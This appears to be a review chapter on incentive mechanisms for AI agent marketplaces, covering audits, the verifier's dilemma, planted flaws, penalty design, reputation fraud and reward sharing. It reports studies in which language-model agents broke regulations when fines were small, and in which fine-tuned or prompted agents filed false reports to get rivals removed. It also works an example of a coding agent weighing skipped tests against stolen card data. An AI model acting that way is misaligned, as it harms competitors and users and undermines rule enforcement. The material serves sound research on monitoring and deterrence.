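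Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. With the bounty, auditors ended up not investing, and companies stayed unsafe where society would have preferred safety. With the refundable payment, many but not all auditors invested. Companies sometimes drifted into being safe regardless of the auditor. Auditors that then stopped investing still kept their payments, which let unsafe behavior return. A much larger payment would persuade more auditors to invest, but it would also slow companies down where the risks are low.

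The refundable payment works only if the government discovers the unsafe companies that auditors miss, as it always does in the model. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to find such misses when training a solver and an auditor, though they haven't tested it. A trusted judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it doesn't, and neither agent knows which answers are in the sample. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both agents can lose reward. Because of the sample, the solver still risks a penalty if the auditor stops flagging answers. If the judge never errs and reviews 5% of unflagged answers, the solver's penalty when caught must be at least 40 to offset a gain of 2 from misbehaving.

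### The verifier's dilemma and planted violations

Even where higher catch rewards do help, they have to rise very steeply as violations become rare. In the inspection game with an audit cost and a false-alarm cost of 1 each, the auditor breaks even at these rewards:

| Share of careless jobs | Catch reward needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 |

The marketplace might be able to afford the last of these, since it would pay out only once per 1,000 audits on average. But the auditor would face long runs of losses, and one that learns from experience might stop auditing before its first catch. If nobody is ever careless, no reward is large enough to make auditing worthwhile, because the auditor never receives it.

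Researchers who work on blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator, call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou explain it in *It Takes Two* (2024). If a system deters all cheating and checking is costly, a verifier does best by reporting success without looking. But if no verifier looks, the system no longer deters cheating. The paper proves that if verifiers can report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no payment rule can have an equilibrium in which the worker and the verifiers are all honest with certainty. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies the same reasoning to checking whether an operator has really trained a model. For any fixed reward for catching a cheat, checking isn't worth the cost once cheating is rare enough.

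*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015 to the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system in which people pay strangers to run large computations and other strangers check the results. If verifiers were paid for each check, they would have no reason to check properly, but if they were paid only for finding errors, they would have no reason to take part unless they expected some. TrueBit therefore pays verifiers for finding errors and occasionally orders a worker to submit a wrong answer so that there are errors to find. On those occasions, it pays the worker for a wrong answer and penalizes a right one.

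A code marketplace could do the same by planting flaws in 10% of jobs. With a catch reward slightly above 19, auditing would pay even if every seller were careful. The auditor would then want to audit everything, so the marketplace would need to select the jobs to be audited and keep their share just above the 20% that deters careless work. Sellers would work carefully, and the auditor would check the jobs selected for it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because some jobs now fail even though every seller is honest. The marketplace would also have to remove any planted flaws the auditor didn't catch before the code reached a buyer.

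Planted flaws work only if auditors can't tell where they are. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that the prize for finding a rare planted error has to be very large, which gives people a strong reason to look for ways to claim it without checking. A worker told to submit a wrong answer must have no reason to tip anyone off. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) examines services that process blockchain transactions in batches and rely on others to spot mistakes. It points out that if only a few known operators make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at their work, and that someone has to cover the deposits those operators lose. As an alternative, it considers hiding small rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a checker can find only by searching properly, so that checkers earn something even when all the work is honest.

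Ordinary mistakes can take the place of planted ones. In a second version of their model, Agarwal and colleagues let both the judge and solvers who are trying to comply make errors. If adverse verdicts are common enough and the reward for a catch is high enough, the auditor gains from auditing even when every solver is trying to comply. This solves the incentive problem, but the auditor then audits everything.

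Planting flaws also requires a trusted party who knows which flaws are planted and can judge any others that auditors report. Many blockchains have no such party, so Zhao and colleagues combine planted items with payments that depend on how each verifier's report compares with the others'. If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier does best by checking and reporting honestly, and it can't expect to profit without checking.

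### Agents that monitor one another

A marketplace can also have its agents check each other instead of using specialist auditors. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) designs such a scheme for a site where agents post content that sometimes breaks the rules. The site uses tokens rather than fines, because an agent could escape a fine by leaving and coming back under a new name. An agent spends one token on each post and can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts and finding violations. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by opening a new account.

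In the simpler case, violations are accidents. If 5% of posts break the rules, a monitor receives 20 tokens for each violation it finds, an average of one token per check. Agents volunteer to monitor when they have fewer than a certain number of tokens, and the site randomly picks one volunteer to check each post. Tokens only pass between agents, so the total stays constant. With too many tokens, nobody would need to monitor, and with too few, agents couldn't afford to post. Alechina and colleagues prove that with enough sufficiently patient agents, there is an approximate equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and catch every violation.

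Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the rules on purpose, because monitors earn tokens only by finding violations. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one, so the monitors would stop checking and agents would start breaking the rules again. This is the verifier's dilemma with the agents themselves as verifiers.

The site can still make violations as rare as it likes. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to the agent, and a prohibited one is worth 2 if uncaught and nothing if a monitor catches it. If monitors check half of all posts, both kinds are worth 1 on average and agents are indifferent. In general, if an uncaught prohibited post is worth κ, the site needs to check a share 1 − 1/κ of posts. This share can be high, such as 90% at κ = 10, because the only punishment is losing the post.

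The site also chooses a target for the share of posts that break the rules, say 2%, and pays monitors 50 tokens per violation found. It adjusts the checking rate to keep violations at the target. When κ is 2, it checks 75% of posts if 4% of recent ones broke the rules. If only 1% did, it stops checking until violations rise again. The site has to tolerate some violations, and even encourage them, because otherwise its monitors would have nothing to find. These violations serve the same purpose as planted flaws, except that half of them go unchecked and appear on the site.

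In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly settled into the pattern the scheme requires and stayed close to it. This supports the token system but doesn't show that agents learning for themselves would choose to monitor. The scheme has another equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the site publish the monitoring strategy and ask agents to follow it. If enough agents do, none gains by refusing.

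## How large penalties should be and how they should grow

Under the deterrence condition, a marketplace can make up for rare audits with larger penalties. But an agent can lose only so much, and a penalty close to that limit can remove the reason to stop at a minor violation. It can also ruin careful agents when an audit wrongly reports them.

### What an agent has to lose

A marketplace can take an agent's stake and destroy the value of its identity, meaning its account and the record attached to it. Unless the marketplace can also collect from the agent's owner, the largest possible penalty is the stake plus the identity's value.

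Suppose a seller has posted a stake of 30, and its record will bring in 50 more in future profit than a new account would, so it can lose at most 80. If it gains 2 from a careless job and audits make no mistakes, the marketplace must audit at least 2/80, or 2.5%, of jobs to deter carelessness. Now suppose a new account costs 1 and buyers treat newcomers just like established sellers. Losing the old account then costs the seller only 1, so the most it can lose falls to 31 and the necessary audit rate rises to 2/31, or about 6.5%. Without a stake, the seller could lose only 1, which is less than it gains from one careless job, so even auditing every job wouldn't deter it.

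In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) calculated how much a community loses when new identities are easy to obtain. In their model, players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, players can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and exploit whoever cooperates with it.

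The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues, which means they cooperate with established players who sometimes exploit them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make a fresh start unattractive. The community then loses about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation. The loss rises to about 11% if a fifth of the players leave each round, so it would be large in a market where agents come and go quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. The monitoring scheme that Alechina and colleagues designed puts a similar burden on newcomers, because new agents start without tokens.

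An entry fee can replace dues, but one fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A player gains 1 by cheating once, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player expects to earn only 10 from a lifetime of honest play, so would not pay that fee to join.

Honest agents get their stake back, so requiring one excludes fewer of them. But a stake ties up money, and someone must have the authority to decide who forfeits it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model agents that can abandon a bad record and start again. They point out that a larger stake can discourage cheating but also make honest work more expensive.

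The other approach is to make identities hard to replace. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier per community, encrypted so that even the intermediary can't tell whose it is. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see when several agents share a principal. The principal could then no longer escape a bad record by launching another agent.

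### Records that agents can fake or cash in

Losing a good record is a penalty only if the record is expensive to rebuild. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries on blockchains where AI agents can register and receive ratings. By May 2026, the registries listed more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

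Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like fake accounts under common control. When Xiong and colleagues discarded these reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no ratings left. An agent has little reason to protect its ratings if it can buy a new set for a few dollars.

Ratings based on payments are harder to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by following chains of past payments outward from sellers that a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

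An agent can also earn a good record honestly and then use it to cheat. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better and longer record attracts more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more. A seller whose record is worth 50 has no reason to cheat for 2, but it might disappear with 200 that a buyer has paid in advance. *AgentValve* (2026) similarly points out that a reputation score in the ERC-8004 registries doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk.

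### Keeping a gap between minor and serious violations

A marketplace that can take everything an agent has shouldn't do so for every violation. Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offense. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement against committing the worse offense.

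Suppose a coding agent under a tight deadline gains 10 by skipping its tests, or 14 if it also copies the card data that passes through the script. The marketplace audits 10% of jobs and always detects both violations. As in the earlier example, the marketplace can take at most 80.

| | Gain | Net gain if both penalties are 80 | Net gain if the penalties are 30 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests | 10 | 2 | 7 |
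| Skip the tests and copy card data | 14 | 6 | 6 |

With equal penalties, the agent does best by copying the data, but with a lower penalty for skipping tests, it does best by skipping the tests without copying the data. The marketplace can't raise the penalty for data theft above 80, so it has to lower the penalty for skipping tests to create a gap between them. The drawback is that agents that gain between 3 and 8 by skipping tests will now skip them. The marketplace could instead audit more often for data theft, much as Stigler expects the state to pursue serious offenders more persistently.

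If every violation carries the maximum penalty, an agent that has already committed one has no further reason to avoid others. This limits Becker's argument for rare audits and the largest possible penalties.

### Penalties that grow with an agent's record

Raising a penalty without cutting audits hurts careful agents. In the earlier market with a 27% audit rate, a penalty of 10 already deters carelessness. Raising the penalty to 40 at the same audit rate would deter no more carelessness, but a careful seller would lose an expected 0.53 per job to wrongful reports, up from 0.13. Careful sellers that earn less than 0.53 per job would be driven out.

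Removal is riskier still, because if a single report leads to removal, a careful agent has a 74% chance of losing its place within 100 jobs. Waiting for a third report cuts this to about 15%, but a careless agent then lasts 14 jobs on average instead of about 5. At a gain of 2 per job, the careless agent gains an average of 28 before removal. The marketplace can recover some of this by fining agents for the first two reports.

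Stigler's reason for treating first offenses lightly is that they may be close to accidents, and the authority can better estimate how inclined someone is to offend the longer it observes them. But growing penalties depend on lasting identities. If accounts are free, an agent can avoid larger penalties by opening a new account after every two reports.

### Fines as prices

A fine can also increase violations by suggesting that the agent may commit them for a fee. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centers where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centers began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

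| Late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something worse, such as the center excluding the child. In their account, parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the delays.

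Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this effect on AI agents in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier. State regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, against $2,800 for the cheapest without a certificate. One version of the instructions did not mention enforcement, while another stated that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

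The weak fine reduced compliance in seven of the twelve models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%. The other five models complied every time in both versions. When the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. The weak fine often reduced compliance more when the instructions mentioned the regulation without ordering the agent to follow it. Kimi K2.5, for example, fell from 93% to 40%.

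These results match the day-care study in that a weak penalty can be worse than none. But the instructions introduced the small fine and the low chance of an audit together, so either could have caused the drop. Also, the company would have paid the fine, not the agent. With 25 trials per version, small differences between models mean little. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models that treat fines as a cost. This conflicts with ordinary deterrence, which requires agents to know what they stand to lose.

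Fines can also be too small to matter. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes simulated markets in which a language model fined other models for anticompetitive pricing. The fines were a few percent of profits and generally had only a minor effect on collusion.

### What each kind of penalty needs

| Penalty | What the agent loses | What the penalty needs to work |
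|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money it holds or will earn | An account or owner to collect from, and an amount large enough to make the violation unprofitable |
| Forfeited stake | A deposit | Agents that can afford the deposit, and an authority that can decide when to take it |
| Reputation loss | Future business | Buyers that check records, and records and identities that are expensive to replace |
| Removal | All future income in the market | A barrier to returning, and evidence good enough to justify a severe penalty |

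A stake is the most useful of these penalties against an agent that plans to leave after one job, since it has no future business to lose. Reputation loss requires no deposit, but it does little to deter a newcomer. A marketplace can combine the two by requiring a large stake from new sellers and reducing it as their records grow, as long as buyers don't entrust a seller with more than the seller could lose.

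### False reports against competitors

A severe penalty can also encourage false reports. If a report can remove an agent from a market, its competitors gain by reporting it even if it has done nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments, each with its own rules.

| Environment | Number of agents | What the agents do | Basis for the rules |
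|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 16 to 64 | Advertise products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | 16 to 64 | Answer the same request in pairs, with five simulated users choosing the winner | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 | Catch fish from a shared lake that can collapse | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

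Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and an agent earned nothing after the system removed it.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers created bad agents in two ways, both using versions of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. In the first, they fine-tuned (further trained) the model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. In the second, they gave the bad agents one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and the last told it to eliminate them by filing reports.

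The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many more false reports, although nobody had trained them to. In its written reasoning, one agent proposed reporting another for selling a competing product. When any report was enough to remove an agent, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones in these two environments.

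The fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake. Among prompted agents, even those with the mildest prompt filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds. The main results for fine-tuned agents also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

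### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. All of them use removal as the penalty, but they differ in how they treat reports.

- Naive removes every agent that another agent reports.
- Checked asks a small language model, the verifier, to review the reported agent's last three rounds of actions. It removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- Backfire works like Checked, but if the verifier rejects a report, it removes the agent that filed it.
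- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. It adds the reporter's score to a running total for the reported agent and calls the verifier once that total reaches 2/3.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but false reports reduce the reporter's reliability by more, and each one costs more than the last.

Checked has no penalty for false reports, so a bad agent can keep filing them until one succeeds. Backfire's penalty is very severe, and it also falls on honest agents that misread a rival's post or that the verifier wrongly overrules. If an honest agent files one report per round and the verifier rejects 10% of them, the agent has a 79% chance of being removed within 15 rounds. If honest agents understood this risk, many might stop reporting.

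After a false report, the other two mechanisms only give the agent's later reports less weight and never remove the agent, so a single mistake does little damage.

### How fast reliability should fall

Let t be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has accepted, and n the number it has rejected. Under RepVote, the agent's reliability is

(2 + t) / (3 + t + n).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two true reports and one false one. True and false reports carry equal weight, so this is a symmetric rule. An asymmetric rule could count each false report three times:

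(2 + t) / (3 + t + 3n).

EscRepVote goes further. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which gives

(2 + t) / (3 + t + 3n(n + 1)/2).

The next table follows an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| Reports of each kind | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
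| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

After ten reports of each kind, it takes two more reports against the same target to call the verifier under the symmetric rule, three under the asymmetric rule and ten under the escalating rule. An agent can report the same target only once per round, so under the escalating rule an agent acting alone would need ten rounds to call the verifier.

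An agent can also file true reports to offset false ones. To keep its reliability at 2/3 or higher, it needs two true reports for each false one under the symmetric rule and six under the asymmetric rule. Out of 300 reports, up to 100 can therefore be false under the symmetric rule and 42 under the asymmetric rule. Only 9 can be false under the escalating rule, because n false reports require 3n(n + 1) true ones, a number that grows quadratically.

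The escalating rule has a drawback for honest agents that submit many reports. If the verifier rejects 5% of an agent's reports, the agent's reliability is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Under the symmetric rule, it would be 0.95 after 1,000. The symmetric rule estimates how often an agent is wrong, which is close to what Stigler recommends, while the escalating rule also punishes agents for how long they have been reporting. A platform that used the escalating rule for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

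### Which agents the mechanisms removed

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of rule-breaking agents and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed by each round. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would produce. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

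| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
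| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

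EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It used less of the verifier's time than Checked in 8 of them, because it ignores many reports from unreliable agents. Backfire was best in 5 of the 6 settings where the prompt pointed bad agents toward abusing the system. In those settings, a false report is good evidence that the reporter is bad. But Backfire did worse than random removal with fine-tuned chatbots. When social media agents had the mildest prompt, it removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

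Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with eight random seeds in the main test, then used four seeds to test how heavily EscRepVote should weigh false reports. With the standard weight of 3, its score for fine-tuned social media agents was 3.40 in the smaller test and 2.76 in the main one. A weight of 3 was best in six of nine settings, but scores rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, so the test only weakly supports that exact value.

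The scores measure which agents each mechanism removed, not whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. The simulations also split agents evenly into good and bad and didn't include attacks designed to fool the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility, which would harm wrongly reported agents less but might deter fewer violations.

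Removed agents could not come back in these simulations. On a platform with free accounts, a reporter whose reliability had fallen to 0.07 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. To deter this, the platform would have to either give newcomers less influence, which is a form of dues, or tie each account to an owner.

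## Reward sharing between agents

Reward sharing can work without anyone finding a violation or showing who committed it, both of which a penalty requires. This is because an agent that gets part of its partner's earnings receives less when its own careless work reduces those earnings.

### How much agents need to share

Suppose each agent keeps a fraction 1 − s of its payoff and splits the remaining fraction s equally among the other agents. Payoffs are net, so agents share costs as well as income.

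In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two coding agents, an agent that was careless toward a careful partner earned 5 and left the partner with 0. With sharing, it keeps 5(1 − s) and gets nothing back. If it works carefully instead, both agents earn 3, and exchanging equal shares leaves each with 3. Careful work is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − s), or s ≥ 0.4.

If the partner is careless, careful work brings in 5s and careless work brings in 1, so careful work is better once s exceeds 0.2. Careful work is therefore a dominant strategy from s = 0.4 upward. At exactly 0.4, an agent with a careful partner is indifferent, so a designer should set s slightly higher.

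| Agent 1's payoff | No sharing | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Agent 2 careful | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Only Agent 1 careful | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both careless | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reward sharing can help even when it is too weak to make both agents careful. At s = 0.3, an agent does best by being careless if its partner is careful, and careful if its partner is careless. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one agent is careful. In each, the pair earns 5 in total, compared with 2 when both are careless.

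*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that enough sharing resolves any dilemma in which each act of cooperation raises the group's total payoff. If each of n agents keeps 1/n of its payoff and splits the rest equally among the others, every agent receives 1/n of the total and so gains whenever the total rises. Agents can often resolve the dilemma by sharing less than this.

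In a public goods game, each of n agents has 1 unit that it can keep or put into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by m, which is more than 1 but less than n, and divides the result equally among all the agents. Without sharing, an agent that contributes pays 1 and gets back only m/n, while each of the others gains m/n. With sharing, contributing changes the agent's payoff by

(1 − s)(m/n − 1) + s(m/n) = s − (1 − m/n).

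Contributing is therefore worthwhile for an agent when s is at least 1 − m/n. With a multiplier of 2, the agents must share 50% of their payoffs in a group of 4, 80% in a group of 10 and 98% in a group of 100. A contribution creates the same total benefit in each case, but each agent receives less of it in a larger group.

A group that can't agree to share enough of its rewards to secure full contributions to a common fund may still get the most valuable part of each contribution. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, consider a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest. With ten agents and multipliers of 5 for the first half and 2 for the second, agents must share just over 50% of their rewards with each other to secure the first half and just over 80% to secure the second.

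### Choosing who receives the share

Agents in a large group don't always need to share much of their reward. Suppose ten coding agents form a ring in which each writes a component for the next. Careful work lowers the writer's reward by 1 and raises the next agent's by 3. If each agent splits what it gives away equally among the other nine, the writer gets only a ninth of what the next agent gives away, so agents must give away at least 75% of their rewards to make careful work worthwhile. If each agent instead gives only to the agent that wrote the component it receives, 25% is enough, however large the ring. Willis and colleagues (2023) work through the three-agent version, where the figures are 40% and 25%.

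*Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Pinheiro and Santos, 2018) also supports local sharing, using simulations of 1,000 agents on networks where each had four neighbors on average. Agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors, gave away a fraction of any payoff above a threshold, and tended to copy neighbors who were doing better.

Sharing with neighbors sustained cooperation where the temptation to defect would otherwise have eliminated it. Cooperation fell sharply when agents instead shared the same fraction with an equal number of randomly chosen agents, and it also fell when they included agents up to four links away. This may be because local sharing returns some of a defector's gains to the neighbors it exploited, which makes those neighbors look more worth copying. The drawback was that populations that ended up cooperating sometimes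 took about ten times as long to settle.

### Shared revenue and private costs

In many teams, members share revenue but pay their own costs. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* analyzes such a team.

According to a 2026 paper, each member of a team of six receives only a sixth of the value its effort creates but bears the whole cost of that effort, and members put in less effort as the team grows.

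Suppose an extra round of testing costs a coding agent 2 and adds 6 to the team's revenue.

| Team size | Agent's gain if the team shares revenue only | Agent's gain if the team shares revenue and costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.4 | 0.4 |

Human teams find it hard to share the burden of effort because nobody can measure effort well. An AI agent's computing bill is easier to measure, so a platform could pool the agents' bills. But a bill shows only how much computing an agent used, and the agent may have used it for something other than testing.

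Dividing the revenue differently can't fully solve this problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which nobody can observe individual effort. The main theorem is that if payments depend only on the team's total output and always add up to exactly that output, the most efficient levels of effort can't be an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof.

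When agents are working at the efficient level, a small cut in effort saves an agent about as much as the team loses in output. Suppose any one of four agents could save effort worth 1 by slacking, which would lower output by 1. To deter this, the slacker's pay must fall by at least 1. Nobody can tell who slacked, so each of the four agents must lose at least 1, and total pay must fall by at least 4. But output has fallen by only 1, so at least 3 units of output would have to be withheld from the team, which a budget-balanced rule doesn't allow.

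The theorem doesn't contradict the thresholds for sharing net payoffs, because those thresholds assume that each agent's own payoff, including its costs, can be shared. Rasmusen shows that the theorem no longer holds when agents are risk-averse.

An outside party can get around the theorem by keeping the output that the team forfeits when it falls short. Suppose efficient output is 12 and each of the four agents must spend 2 on effort. The outsider pays each agent 2.5 if output reaches 12 and nothing if it doesn't, and keeps the rest. An agent that slacks then saves at most 2 in effort but loses 2.5 in pay. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

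The outsider also creates problems. If agents expect a teammate to slack, they will slack too, since the team will miss the target anyway. The outsider earns 2 when the team succeeds but 11 if output is 11, so it could profit by bribing one agent to slack slightly. A developer training a team of agents isn't limited by a budget, because it can create as many reward points as it needs, so it can give every agent the whole team's reward.

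Language models may still contribute less in larger teams. Malenfant varied the number of agents in the game where each can give up reward to uncover a hazard that threatens another. Doing so meant losing 0.10 and forgoing a safe reward of 0.35. Team success was worth 0.50 and required every agent to avoid its hazard.

| Share of agents that looked | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
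| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 74% | 38% | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37% | 46% | 41% | 44% |

The reward for success stayed at 0.50, so diluted rewards can't explain the decline, but a larger team makes success less certain. An agent that earns 0.50 from team success breaks even on looking only if it is 90% sure that all the others will do their part. With nine others, each would have to be almost 99% reliable. Teams of ten Sol agents succeeded in 69% of episodes, while Opus teams of six or more never did. Muse Spark's decline is harder to interpret because the model also gave more invalid responses in larger teams.

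### Contracts between learning agents

An agreement to share rewards is of little use if an agent can back out after a profitable round. Willis and colleagues (2023) suggest enforcing agreements through legal contracts or through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. Agents could also submit programs that act for them and inspect one another before committing.

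In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards in simple video games, then required them to share a fraction of their rewards and gradually raised that fraction. In one game, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never grow back once it is bare. During the initial training, the agents learned to strip the patches. They later collected an average of 295 apples when sharing 67% of their rewards and 540 when sharing 71%.

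In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. The estimated threshold was between 71% and 75%. One agent only cleaned, and its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. In both games, agents that had not first learned to be selfish could learn to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Further tests showed that agents were generally better off cooperating even without sharing, so the game wasn't a social dilemma. A designer should check that selfish behavior is the problem before making agents share rewards.

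A contract can also attach payments to particular actions. In the coding agents' dilemma, it could require a careless agent to pay 2 to a careful partner. Exploiting the partner would then earn 5 − 2 = 3, the same as under 40% sharing. But someone would have to verify which agent was careless, whereas sharing requires only a record of payoffs. Willis and colleagues also note that in complex settings, agents would have to agree on payments for every combination of actions in every situation.

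Agents may prefer to let others sign a contract to contribute while they stay out. In the ten-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 2, each agent gets 2 if all ten contribute. An agent that stays out while the other nine contribute keeps its own 1 and receives 1.8 from the fund, for a total of 2.8. A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign removes this incentive, because an agent that refuses would be left with 1.

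### Learned payments and gifts

Before 2025, researchers mostly studied learned payments with small learning programs rather than language models. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner that could raise or lower each of two learners' payoffs by up to 3. The planner chose payments by predicting how they would change the learners' next update.

They tested it on the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. In Chicken, an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, cooperation is best if the partner cooperates too, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds. For the last row, the researchers measured it 4,000 rounds after they switched the planner off.

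| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
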